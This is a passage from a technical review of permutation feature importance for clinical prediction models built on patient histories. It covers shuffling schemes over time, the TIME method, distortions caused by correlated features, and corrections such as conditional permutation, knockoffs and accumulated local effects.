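Importance measured by AUC will also be zero for a variable that makes the predicted probabilities more accurate without changing how the model ranks patients. One way to deal with this is to report several measures, as *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality* does for a recurrent network trained on COVID-19 patients. It plots the effect of each shuffle on the F-score, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and warns that a shuffle may improve performance for one outcome.

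### No direction, and no individual patient

Permutation importance does not show whether high or low values of a feature raise the predicted risk. In the four-patient example, high values meant high risk, but the importance would still have been 0.5 if low values had meant high risk and the model had learned that. Some features have no single direction. Blood potassium is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so a good model might depend on it heavily in both directions. Norgeot, Lituiev and colleagues (2018), in *Time Aggregation and Model Interpretation for Deep Multivariate Longitudinal Patient Outcome Forecasting*, list the missing direction as a limitation. They suggest recording the change in predicted probability instead of the change in AUC, and add that this would take more thought for continuous variables.

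The score also doesn't apply to any one patient. A single patient has no AUC, because an AUC compares cases with controls. Each patient does have a loss, but averaging it over the cohort hides which patients were affected. A small rise in the average loss could mean slightly worse predictions for everybody or much worse predictions for a few, and some patients' predictions may have improved.

### Three ways to shuffle a history

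In a table with one value of each variable per patient, the only obvious way to shuffle a variable is to swap its values between patients. A patient history records a variable at many times, so the analyst can swap the variable's whole history between patients, swap only the part within one time window, or reorder the values within each patient's history.

Suppose a network computes risk from the change in creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, between day 1 and day 3. Creatinine rises in the two cases (1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4) and falls in the two controls (3, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2), so the AUC is 1. The table shows the importance under each scheme, averaged over all shuffles, with ties counted as half.

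| What the analyst shuffles | Question it answers | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history, between patients | Does accuracy depend on creatinine at all? | 0.50 |
| Day 1 only, between patients | Does it depend on the day 1 value? | 0.19 |
| Day 2 only, between patients | Does it depend on the day 2 value? | 0 |
| Day 3 only, between patients | Does it depend on the day 3 value? | 0.19 |
| Order of days, within each patient | Does it depend on when each value occurred? | 0.50 |

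The scores for the three days add up to 0.38, not 0.50. Swapping day 3 leaves day 1 in place, and the cases happen to start lower than the controls, so the network can still rank most pairs correctly. The scores for separate times generally do not add up to the score for the variable as a whole.

The network in this example uses a trend, but the last row alone doesn't show this. A network that used only the day 3 value would also score 0.50, because reordering the days often puts a different value on day 3 and ruins its predictions. To test whether a pattern over time matters, the analyst has to reorder values only within the period the network uses. For the day 3 network, that period is a single day, so there is nothing to reorder.

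The simplest scheme to program shuffles each time step separately. The COVID-19 study did this, with 100 shuffles for each time step of each variable. But the network can still use the neighbouring readings, and this was probably also true when Meng and colleagues shuffled single hours. If a laboratory value has been carried forward for 12 hours, shuffling one hour leaves 11 copies of it, so each hour may look unimportant even if the variable is essential.

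### Unequal lengths, missing values and time stamps

Whole histories can be swapped directly only if they have the same length, so a patient with three visits can't simply receive the glucose history of a patient with 50. Norgeot and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each record into three windows of 100 days and keeping the latest value in each. An analyst could also swap histories only between patients with similar numbers of visits, but the score would then measure only how much the model relies on glucose differences among such patients.

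The length of a record and the timing of visits can also predict the outcome. Sood trained an LSTM on the records of 28,101 patients to predict asthma attacks in the next 90 days. Its AUC was 0.757 with all features and 0.537 with every feature erased. The second figure is a little better than guessing, probably because the number of events in each record remained. The table shows the AUC after Sood erased one group of features at a time.

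| Features erased | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.757 |
| Demographic details | 0.753 |
| Drugs and procedures | 0.700 |
| Time between events | 0.696 |
| Coded diagnoses | 0.664 |
| Everything | 0.537 |

The time between events mattered about as much as all the drugs and procedures. These tests erased values instead of shuffling them, but if the diagnosis codes were shuffled and each patient kept their own number and timing of visits, the network could still use that visit pattern. The score would then measure what the codes add to the pattern, and would understate the total information the network gets from the diagnoses.

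Missing-value indicators cause a similar leak. Suppose a network receives a lactate value for every hour and a yes-or-no column for whether the laboratory measured it. Shuffling only the values leaves the column intact, and the column can help predict the outcome on its own. The shuffling also produces odd records in which a value is marked as measured but is really an average filled in for another patient's missing value. Sood groups each variable with its indicator and shuffles them together.

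### TIME

Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, combined these shuffles in a method called TIME (Temporal Importance Model Explanation). For each variable, TIME estimates the overall importance, finds the period that matters most and tests whether the order of values in that period matters.

It starts by swapping the variable's whole history between patients many times:

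importance = average of (loss with the swapped history − loss with the real history)

The average runs over all patients and all shuffles. A significance test uses the same shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles with a mean loss no higher than the original + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If the network doesn't benefit from the variable, it should predict no better from the real histories than from shuffled ones, and p will usually be large. If all 200 shuffles raise the loss, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Reversing the comparison detects variables that make predictions worse, which can be a sign of overfitting.

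TIME then finds the important window. It searches for the longest stretch at the start of the history that, when shuffled, accounts for less than (1 − γ)/2 of the variable's overall importance, and then for a similar stretch at the end. The window is what remains between them. The user chooses γ. With γ = 0.9, each discarded stretch may account for up to 5% of the variable's importance.

Sood works through a variable with four time steps, of which only the first two matter. Its overall importance is 3.24 and γ is 0.95, so TIME discards a stretch of steps only if shuffling it scores below 0.081. Shuffling steps 1 and 2 together scores 3.168 and shuffling step 1 alone scores 0.126, so TIME discards nothing from the start. From the other end, steps 2 to 4 score 0.126, which is also too high, but steps 3 and 4 score −0.072, so TIME discards them. This leaves steps 1 and 2 as the window. Step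 1 scores so little alone because step 2 carries much the same information, which is also why TIME shuffles stretches instead of single steps.

TIME next swaps the window's values between patients to get the window's score and p-value. It then reorders the values within the window to test whether their order matters.

With dozens of variables and several tests for each, some will look significant by chance. TIME limits this by testing in stages. A variable goes on to the window test only if its overall importance is significant, and to the order test only if its window is. At each stage TIME applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For k tests, this sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

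r-th smallest p-value ≤ r × q / k

It accepts the r tests with the smallest p-values. The user chooses q, the tolerated share of false discoveries among the accepted results. Sood and Craven set q to 0.1.

An intensive-care model with 76 variables over 48 hours has 3,648 separate inputs. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, and at least 182 inputs must reach that minimum before the procedure accepts any. Testing the 76 whole variables first lowers that number to four. This probably explains why shuffling single hours with the same correction found nothing in the model that Sood and Craven analysed.

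### How well TIME works

Sood and Craven first tested TIME on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 instances, ten variables and 20 time steps. Only five variables in each dataset were relevant, each in a single time window. The models were formulas designed to be 90% accurate. They compared TIME with methods including SAGE, which extends SHAP from individual predictions to a model's overall loss.

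| Method | Relevant variables found | False share of those marked | Windows marked (true number: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 93% | 4% | 4.9 |
| Shuffling single time steps | 84% | 16% | 9.3 |
| SAGE | 81% | 19% | 11.1 |
| LIME | 71% | 29% | 8.5 |
| Replacing values with zero | 68% | 32% | 8.1 |

TIME did best, even though Sood and Craven gave only the other methods the number of relevant variables to mark. It was also about four times faster than shuffling single steps. But the artificial models suited TIME, because each relevant variable had exactly one continuous window, which is what TIME assumes. If a real network used the first and last days of a stay, TIME would return one long window that included all the days in between. TIME was also less reliable at detecting whether order mattered within a window than at finding the relevant variables.

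They then analysed an LSTM from a public set of benchmark models for MIMIC-III. The model predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. Thirteen percent of the patients died. TIME used the 3,221 stays in the validation set and marked 31 of the 76 variables as important. Almost all the windows covered the later part of the 48 hours, and the order of the values mattered for some variables, so the network may be using trends.

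Nobody knows which inputs this network actually relies on, so Sood and Craven checked the result by retraining. They kept only the 31 variables, set the values outside their windows to zero and trained a new LSTM. Its AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original. Networks trained on 31 randomly chosen variables and windows averaged 0.801, which shows that much of the record is redundant. Retraining on the inputs that single-step shuffling ranked highest gave 0.837, so by this test TIME was no more accurate than the simpler method. TIME's advantage was that it gave readers 31 windows to examine instead of 225 scattered fragments. Like remove and retrain, this check is better evidence of which inputs carry information than of which ones the original network used.

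When Sood repeated the analysis, grouping related variables with their missing-value indicators, TIME identified 27 important variables instead of 31, with shorter windows. The AUC of a model retrained on the selected variables hardly changed, at 0.833. The choice of groups therefore affects which variables are identified as important, even when it has little effect on accuracy.

TIME requires regular measurements and histories of equal length, so it suits hourly intensive-care data better than clinic visits. Sood and Craven warn that swapping values can produce unrealistic records and inflate the scores of correlated variables.

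### Two clinical models

In *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data* (2019), Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues trained a GRU network to predict whether a patient's rheumatoid arthritis would be under control at the next visit. Its AUC was 0.91 on 116 test patients. The history of disease activity scores, which rheumatologists assign from joint counts and overall assessments, had a combined permutation importance of 40. Time was next at 11, then current steroid treatment at 4, and two blood tests for inflammation scored 3 and 2. The researchers concluded that more than 20 variables contributed significantly.

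The high importance score for past disease activity is believable, although the paper also calls a patient's latest disease activity score a poor predictor. It bases this on a baseline that took each patient's latest category and switched it at random for some patients. Only 25% of training patients changed category between visits, so predicting no change would have been right about 75% of the time.

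The smaller scores are less certain because the model had 165 inputs, counting each variable in each time window separately, and several could pass an uncorrected test by chance. In their 2018 paper on the same disease, Norgeot and colleagues had concluded that the inflammation tests were not important. They replaced one variable in one window with a random value from the training patients and averaged over 20 repeats. Recent windows again mattered most. Steroid prescriptions ranked second, and the researchers left open whether confounding by indication explained this.

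In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) used permutation importance to investigate why a model did worse in another country. LiSep LSTM predicts septic shock, a severe drop in blood pressure caused by infection, at every hour of an intensive-care stay. When they trained it on patients in Amsterdam, it had an AUC of 0.89 there but only 0.60 on American patients from MIMIC-III. A version trained on the American data had an AUC of 0.77 in Amsterdam.

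The five most important variables differed between the two sites. When a model moved to the other site, the importance of laboratory tests shrank or reversed, while the importance of vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate shrank less. A reversed score means that the model did better with shuffled values than with real ones, so what it had learned about those tests was misleading at the new hospital. Tan and colleagues concluded that the models relied on local laboratory practice, and that training on both sites made them rely more on basic physiology.

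Permutation importance scores depend on the data as well as the model. Blood urea nitrogen, another kidney test, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the American data. A test that a hospital rarely records can't score highly there, whatever its medical value, because shuffling mostly exchanges one filled-in value for another. The study's criteria for sepsis also included heart rate and breathing rate, so part of their importance may come from that definition.

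In the prepared data, each row was one admission at one hour, and Tan and colleagues describe shuffling a whole column. If they did this across all the rows, each hourly heart rate in a patient's history would come from a different person and a different time in the stay. The drop in AUC would then combine the loss of the patient's own values, the loss of any trend, and the effect of heart rates that jump about in a way that never occurred in the training data.

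## What correlated features do to a permutation score

In the four-patient example, the model had only one input, so shuffling it removed everything the model used. A health record contains thousands of inputs, and many of them are correlated. Shuffling creatinine leaves urea in place, and shuffling a diagnosis leaves the drug that treats it. Depending on the model, this can make the shuffled feature's score misleadingly low or high.

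Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre noted in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) that researchers had not reached a consensus on how correlation affects importance scores. Small examples show why correlation can either raise or lower a score. The examples below use squared error instead of AUC to keep the arithmetic short, and every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

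### One measurement recorded twice

Suppose the outcome equals one laboratory value, x, which has variance 1, and a model predicts the outcome perfectly by giving x a weight of 1. Shuffling replaces x with another patient's value, x′, so the squared error rises from 0 to (x − x′)². The two values are independent, so the squared error averages Var(x) + Var(x′) = 2.0, which is the permutation importance of x.

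Now suppose the record contains the value twice, because two hospital systems both store it, and the model gives each copy a weight of 0.5. The predictions are the same as before. Shuffling one copy produces an error of 0.5(x − x′), whose average square is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The measurement is as useful as before, but each copy scores only a quarter of what the single value did, an effect called dilution.

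The two scores add up to 1.0, less than the original 2.0. With k copies, each weighted 1/k, the score for each copy is 2/k².

| Copies | Score for each copy | Sum of the scores | Score if all copies move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The copies don't have to be exact. Gregorutti and colleagues worked out the score for p normally distributed features when each has correlation c with the others and correlation τ with the outcome. If the model is the best possible predictor,

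importance of each feature = 2 × (τ / (1 − c + pc))²

With τ = 0.7, a feature on its own scores 0.98. Two such features that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other score 0.27 each, and five score 0.05 each. An independent feature with a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome would score 0.32 and rank above both features in the pair.

Gregorutti and colleagues saw the same effect in a random forest. Two strongly correlated features scored below four independent ones that were less closely related to the outcome. When they removed one of the pair and retrained the forest, the other ranked first.

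Dilution can reduce a useful feature's score almost to zero. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, classified wheat kernels by measurements that included area, perimeter and compactness. Compactness helps to distinguish the varieties, but it is calculated from area and perimeter, and its score in the forest was close to zero. Health records also contain many variables calculated from others. Laboratories estimate kidney filtration from creatinine, age and sex, so the estimate may score very low in a model that also includes those three.

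*TempShap* (2026) ranked the inputs of time-series forecasting models and then deleted them in rank order. On datasets with redundant series, deleting inputs in the order given by a leave-one-out method eventually stopped reducing performance, while following a ranking that considered inputs in combination kept reducing it. Where redundancy was rare, the rankings did about equally well. Like permutation importance, leave-one-out tests one input while its near-copies stay in place.

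### Two features that each count

In the next example the outcome is x₁ + x₂. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the model correctly gives each a weight of 1. Shuffling x₁ has this effect:

error before = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = 0

error after = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁′ + x₂) = x₁ − x₁′

average squared error after = Var(x₁) + Var(x₁′) = 2.0

The x₂ terms cancel, so the score is 2.0 whatever the correlation. But at a correlation of 0.9, x₂ can account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in x₁. Anyone who reads the score as the accuracy that x₁ adds to the rest of the record will therefore overestimate that accuracy, an error called inflation.

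Dilution and inflation follow from the same rule. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the score is

importance = 2 × weight² × variance

Correlation between features can affect the permutation score only by changing the weights the model gives them. Gregorutti and colleagues hold each feature's correlation with the outcome fixed, so the model needs less weight on each feature as the features become more correlated with each other. In the two-feature example, the weights stay at 1 and each feature's correlation with the outcome rises, because each feature also carries information about the other.

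The score of 2.0 overstates what x₁ adds once the model has x₂. The separate scores for x₁ and x₂ also understate the pair's combined contribution. They add up to 4.0, but permuting x₁ and x₂ together, as a pair, raises the error by twice the variance of their sum, which is 2 × 3.8 = 7.6.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) show in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that a feature's permutation score need not shrink as the feature becomes a copy of another. They require that, as two features become the same, an explanation should approach the one for a single merged feature. Permutation importance fails this requirement for a model that adds two features, because shuffling one still causes a large loss as the correlation approaches 1. In the example above, the score is 2.0 at a correlation of 0.9, 0.99 or 1, whereas a merged feature would have a weight of 2 and score 8.0.

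Their argument assumes a fixed model, but when two features are identical, the data do not determine how to divide the weight between them. Weights of 1.9 and 0.1 would predict exactly as well as 1 and 1, but the permutation scores would be 7.22 and 0.02 instead of 2 each.

Collinear features carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are collinear, no importance ranking taken from a single model can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. If two features are interchangeable, retraining can reverse their order half the time. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. That survey used SHAP, but the proof applies to importance rankings in general.

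### A patient with someone else's creatinine

Failing kidneys clear less creatinine and less urea, so the two usually rise together. Shuffling creatinine can give a patient in kidney failure a healthy person's creatinine while leaving their urea high. The model then has to extrapolate, or predict from combinations of values that rarely occur in its training data.

Suppose both tests are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Their standardised values differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations in about one real patient in 1,250. Shuffling one of the tests raises this to 29% of patients. Much of the score therefore comes from predictions on pairs of values that were rare in training, so the model had little data from which to learn to predict them accurately.

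High urea with normal creatinine occurs, for example, with bleeding in the upper gut or dehydration. A flexible model may have learned from a few such patients that the combination is dangerous. Shuffling creatinine would make many patients with kidney disease look like bleeding patients, and the resulting errors would count towards creatinine's importance.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permutation scores so often exaggerate the importance of correlated features because shuffling forces the model to extrapolate. (The 2021 journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, adds Zhou as an author.) In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give other impossible cases in *Trustworthy Feature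 Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, including retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

### Why forests and neural networks suffer more

Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

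Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and only x₁ and x₂ could be correlated. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time. With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have equal weights, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

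In a variant with smaller weights on x₁ and x₂, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

A simpler experiment shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The forest's predictions followed x₁ where there were training cases. There were none where one feature was high and the other low, and there the predictions also depended on x₂. Shuffling x₂ creates many such combinations, so x₂ received a higher score than it should have.

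This happens because a decision tree divides the feature space into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. A leaf that covers an area with no training cases must also cover an area that has some. For the patient with high urea and a normal creatinine value taken from someone else, some trees would therefore average over healthy patients and others over patients in kidney failure. Either average may be far from the original prediction.

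Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on the same problem and found that their predictions varied much more in corners of the feature space with no training data than near the data. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates alike, so these fluctuations raise the permutation score even if they average out across networks.

A linear model applies the same weight to a feature in impossible patients as in real ones. Its predictions for the impossible patients may be wrong if the true relationship is curved, but each feature's permutation score still follows from its weight and variance. The score can still be inflated, as it was in the two-feature example, where a linear model had exactly the right weights.

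Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and got a different result for neural networks. They compared each score with the part of a feature's contribution that the other features can't supply. For x₁, that part falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The scores from the linear model and the neural network stayed near 0.167, about five times too high by this standard. The forest's score rose even higher. Their network had learned the formula almost perfectly, which probably explains why it extrapolated about as well as the linear model.

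On real data, their worst case was a linear regression that predicted Boston house prices and included the product of every pair of features. The permutation score for the share of land zoned for large plots was about 220, but only 0.72 when the replacement values were restricted to realistic ones. Predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of only about 84, so shuffling the zoning values made this accurate model far worse than using the average. The products are the likely cause, since multiplying two values that don't belong together can give a number far outside the normal range. On the same data, extrapolation inflated some of the neural network's scores several-fold but had little effect on the random forest's. The type of model therefore doesn't reliably indicate how badly its scores are distorted.

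In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) show that the distortion can reverse a ranking. They trained random forests on eight features, six of them in two groups of three with a correlation of 0.75 within each group. The permutation scores ranked the two independent features last. Shuffling features only among similar cases moved those two to first place. In another simulation, the scores of a group with a correlation of only 0.25 were hardly inflated.

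A table of correlations won't show every dependence between features that can inflate their scores. Foote and Krizanc also used the sine and cosine of a random angle as features. The two are uncorrelated, but together their values always lie on a circle, and shuffling one feature moves cases off it. The forest's scores for both were again inflated. A clinical variable that is dangerous at both extremes could likewise be related to another variable without being correlated with it.

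### Why patient histories are a hard case

Successive measurements of the same test are usually correlated, often strongly, and this lowers the score for any single day. If ten daily values each had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and 0.9 with one another, the formula of Gregorutti and colleagues would give each day a score of about 0.01, compared with 0.98 for one day used alone. In real data, correlations weaken as the days get further apart, so these figures are only a rough guide.

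The opposite happens if the model uses a trend. Suppose the outcome is today's value minus yesterday's, and the two values again have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome has a variance of only 0.2, because the two values are usually close. Shuffling yesterday's value adds 2.0 to the squared error, ten times the outcome's variance. Gregorutti and colleagues describe an equivalent case, in which two negatively correlated features have the same effect, and the model needs both because they move in opposite directions.

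A recurrent network may average some measurements over time and track changes in others, so shuffling single days could dilute some scores and inflate others within the same model. Shuffling can also make a patient's creatinine jump to four times its usual level for a single day. A network that has learned to treat a sudden rise as a sign of acute kidney injury would react to the jump, and its hidden state could carry the reaction through the following days. Swapping whole histories between patients avoids these false jumps but still combines one patient's creatinine with another's urea. None of the simulations above used a recurrent network, so they don't measure how large these effects are.

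Diagnoses and their treatments cause the same difficulty. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a diabetes code, and that 60 of those 100 take insulin while nobody else does. Shuffling the diabetes code leaves about 54 of the 60 insulin users without it, although the training data contained no such patients. If the network relies mainly on insulin, the diabetes code will score close to zero. If it has learned a rule that combines the two, the score may mostly reflect how the network handles insulin without a diabetes code.

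Test results are also correlated with the decision to order the test. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and been graded on the standard American scale of physical health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Shuffling a test's values leaves the pattern of testing in place, as in the earlier lactate example. The model can still use that pattern, so the test gets a lower permutation score.

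Severity also makes otherwise largely unrelated inputs correlate, because sicker patients have more of nearly everything in the record. Even weak correlations can heavily dilute scores when many features share them. Suppose 200 features each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and only 0.1 with one another. By the same formula, each would score about 0.0004, compared with 0.18 for one of them on its own. The finding that a correlation of 0.25 did little harm concerned inflation in a group of three features, so it doesn't rule out dilution in a large group.

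Near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a whole area of medicine. Dilution may also explain why Norgeot and colleagues found inflammation tests unimportant in their 2018 work on rheumatoid arthritis, because those tests overlap with each other, with their own earlier values and probably with past disease activity.

### What correlation does to attention

A model can also divide attention weight among inputs that carry the same information. If two visits give the network identical vectors, only their combined weight affects the prediction. Weights of 0.50 and 0.10 therefore have the same effect as 0.10 and 0.50, although the larger weight falls on a different visit.

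Repetition can also change which visit looks most important. Suppose a patient has four visits with the same heart failure codes and one visit for a skin complaint. The scoring function gives each heart failure visit a 2 and the skin visit a 2.5. After softmax, the skin visit has a weight of 0.29 and each heart failure visit has 0.18. The skin visit looks most important, even though the heart failure visits together have 71% of the weight.

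Reading an attention map doesn't alter the patient's record, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. Dilution is also easier to correct than in permutation importance, because the weights of identical vectors can be added, whereas adding the permutation scores of two identical features gives the wrong total. In an ordinary recurrent model, though, it is hard to know which weights to add, because the hidden states also carry information from earlier visits, so matching codes don't guarantee matching vectors.

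## Corrections for correlated features and the question each one answers

In the two-feature example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂, the features have a correlation of 0.9, and the model gives each a weight of 1. Shuffling x₁ gives it an importance score of 2.0, although x₂ carries most of the same information. Statisticians have proposed several replacements for this score, which give different values for x₁ mostly because they measure different things.

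### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation shuffles x₁ only among patients with similar values for the other features. A patient with high urea receives the creatinine value of another patient with high urea, so the model does little extrapolation.

To find the score in the example, split x₁ into the part that x₂ predicts and a remainder r:

x₁ = 0.9x₂ + r

The first part has a variance of 0.81, which leaves 0.19 for r. Patients with the same x₂ differ only in r, so shuffling among them replaces r with another patient's r′:

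error after = (x₁ + x₂) − (0.9x₂ + r′ + x₂) = r − r′

average squared error after = 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38

The model made no errors before the shuffle, so the score is 0.38. It measures how much this trained model gains from the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict.

Real patients are rarely exactly alike, and the versions of the method differ mainly in how they find a realistic replacement value. Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation for random forests in 2008. According to Zhu and Apley (2025) in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, the procedure selects the features most correlated with the one under test, then shuffles its values within bins made from the forest's split points. If there are many such features, the bins have to be wide, and shuffling again produces unrealistic combinations.

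Fisher and colleagues set out three versions that work with any model. Matching swaps values only between patients who are identical on all the other features. Weighting keeps every swap but multiplies each loss by

weight = P(x₁ given x₂) / P(x₁)

An impossible combination, such as a pregnant man, then has no effect on the result. Both versions suit a few discrete features. Thirty yes-or-no codes have more than a billion possible combinations, so exact matches would be rare.

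The third version trains a second model to predict x₁ from the other features and shuffles that model's errors, called residuals, as the derivation above shuffled r. It needs no matches, but it assumes the residuals follow the same distribution for everyone.

Diagnosis codes break that assumption. Of the earlier 1,000 patients, 100 have a diabetes code, and only 60 patients, all among those 100, use insulin. The second model would predict 1 for insulin users and about 0.04 for everyone else. A patient with the code but no insulin has a residual of 0.96, and adding this to an insulin user's prediction gives 1.96, although the code can only be 0 or 1. Matching on insulin avoids this problem because all 60 insulin users keep their code and the other 40 codes are shuffled only among the 940 patients who don't use insulin.

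Borgonovo and colleagues found a milder form of the same fault in numerical data. When two uniformly distributed features had a correlation of 0.95, shuffling residuals put some new values outside the range of the real ones. They fix this by converting each value to a normal score based on its rank, shuffling residuals on that scale, and converting back. This keeps the new values in range. The new values also follow the original joint distribution if the correlations between the normal scores capture all the dependence between the features, an assumption known as a Gaussian copula.

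In the ten-feature simulation, this method removed nearly all the inflation in x₁'s score for the linear model and the neural network. The random forest's scores were more variable. In the Boston housing regression, property tax and access to highways replaced zoning as the top features, which matched the results from the neural network trained on the same data.

### Testing a conditional score

A small conditional score may reflect a weak feature or only chance. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) address this in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*. They first show that a useless feature will score about zero if either the main model has learned to ignore it or the replacement values are realistic, a property they call double robustness.

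The usual confidence intervals fail when the true importance is zero, because the normal approximation behind them breaks down. Some statisticians widen the intervals by a safety margin, which makes real effects harder to detect. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead compare each patient's loss before and after the conditional shuffle with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. Unrealistic replacement values can raise the false positive rate, but by no more than the total variation distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event.

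On a breast cancer dataset with an added useless feature that was correlated with the real ones, the test identified real features while controlling false positives. Tests with a safety margin identified no real features.

Their approach assumes that the inputs have a simpler relationship to each other than to the outcome, for example because one device measured them all. That is doubtful for health records. Whether a patient is prescribed furosemide depends on diagnoses, earlier tests, other drugs and the doctor, and may be as hard to predict as heart failure.

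### Drop-and-refit

Drop-and-refit importance removes x₁ and trains a new model without it. In the example, the new model can use x₂ to stand in for most of x₁, so the best it can do is predict 1.9x₂:

error = (x₁ + x₂) − 1.9x₂ = x₁ − 0.9x₂ = r

average squared error = 0.19

The score is half the conditional score because the new model in effect replaces the missing r with its average, zero. After a conditional shuffle, the old model uses another patient's r′, which adds a second 0.19.

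Hooker and Mentch derived this factor of two for linear models. Reyero Lobo and colleagues extended it to other models under squared error and found a way to get the drop-and-refit score without refitting. If the analyst draws k replacement values for each patient and averages the k predictions, the score becomes 0.19 × (1 + 1/k), which is 0.38 for one draw and 0.192 for a hundred. Multiplying by k/(k + 1) then gives the drop-and-refit score of 0.19. The derivation depends on squared error, so the same correction doesn't work for a drop in AUC.

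Drop-and-refit creates no unrealistic patients, but Fisher and colleagues point out that it compares two models and so doesn't measure how much either one relies on x₁. As with remove and retrain, an input that the deployed network needs will score zero if the refitted network can use a duplicate instead.

Training noise is also a problem. If accuracy varied between seeds as much as it did for Madhyastha and Jain's LSTM on the diabetes task, the difference in accuracy between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, probably enough to hide the effect of most single codes. Averaging over several seeds reduces this noise but requires more training.

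Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling a feature in the training data and then retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same. They used this method to rank 14 features in a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. They warn that an analyst who selected features by ordinary permutation might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

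### Shuffling correlated features as a group

Conditional permutation and drop-and-refit can both make an essential measurement look worthless. If the record contains two exact copies of a laboratory value, each copy scores zero because the other contains the same information. In the two-feature example, the conditional scores add up to 0.76, whereas shuffling x₁ and x₂ together gives a score of 7.6.

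Hooker and Mentch show that the joint score can't be calculated from any of the single-feature scores they discuss. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain the model. But 300 codes form 44,850 pairs, so in practice someone has to choose the groups in advance, for example by grouping all kidney tests.

Shuffling a group of correlated features together takes no more computation than shuffling one feature, and it keeps creatinine consistent with urea. It still separates the group from the rest of the record. A patient could be given another patient's abnormal kidney results but keep their own drug list, so the groups have to be broad enough to contain the strongest correlations. Broad groups give less detail, though, because a high score for "kidney tests" doesn't show which test the network uses.

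### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. Analysts generate it without using the outcome, so it adds no information about who fell ill. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries, but an analyst can also replace the real feature with its knockoff and measure the rise in error.

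In the two-feature example, if the features are normally distributed, a standard method produces a copy of x₁ whose correlation is 0.8 with x₁ and 0.9 with x₂. Replacing x₁ with this copy adds 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.40 to the squared error, which is close to the conditional score. Other methods are also valid, and a copy that correlated more strongly with x₁ would give a lower score.

Borgonovo and colleagues generated knockoffs on the normal-score scale, and in the ten-feature simulation the results were again close to the correct values for the linear model and the neural network. In the housing regression, however, the zoning feature still scored 54 with knockoffs, against 0.72 with conditional permutation. The two scores should be similar in theory, so the 75-fold gap suggests that at least one method was still producing unrealistic houses. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that Gaussian methods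 of generating replacement values often perform poorly in practice because the correlations are hard to estimate.

### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley avoid taking values from other patients. To score creatinine, they divide its range into intervals with equal numbers of patients. For each patient, they subtract the model's prediction at the bottom of that patient's interval from its prediction at the top, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. They average these differences within each interval and keep a running total of the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. The running total forms a curve that shows how predictions change with creatinine, and the importance is the variance of the curve's height over all patients.

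In the two-feature example, the weight of 1 makes every difference equal to the width of its interval. The curve is therefore x₁ plus a constant, and the importance is the variance of x₁, which is 1. The correlation with x₂ does not affect this result. For any linear model, this score is half the unrestricted score, but computing it does not require large jumps in x₁.

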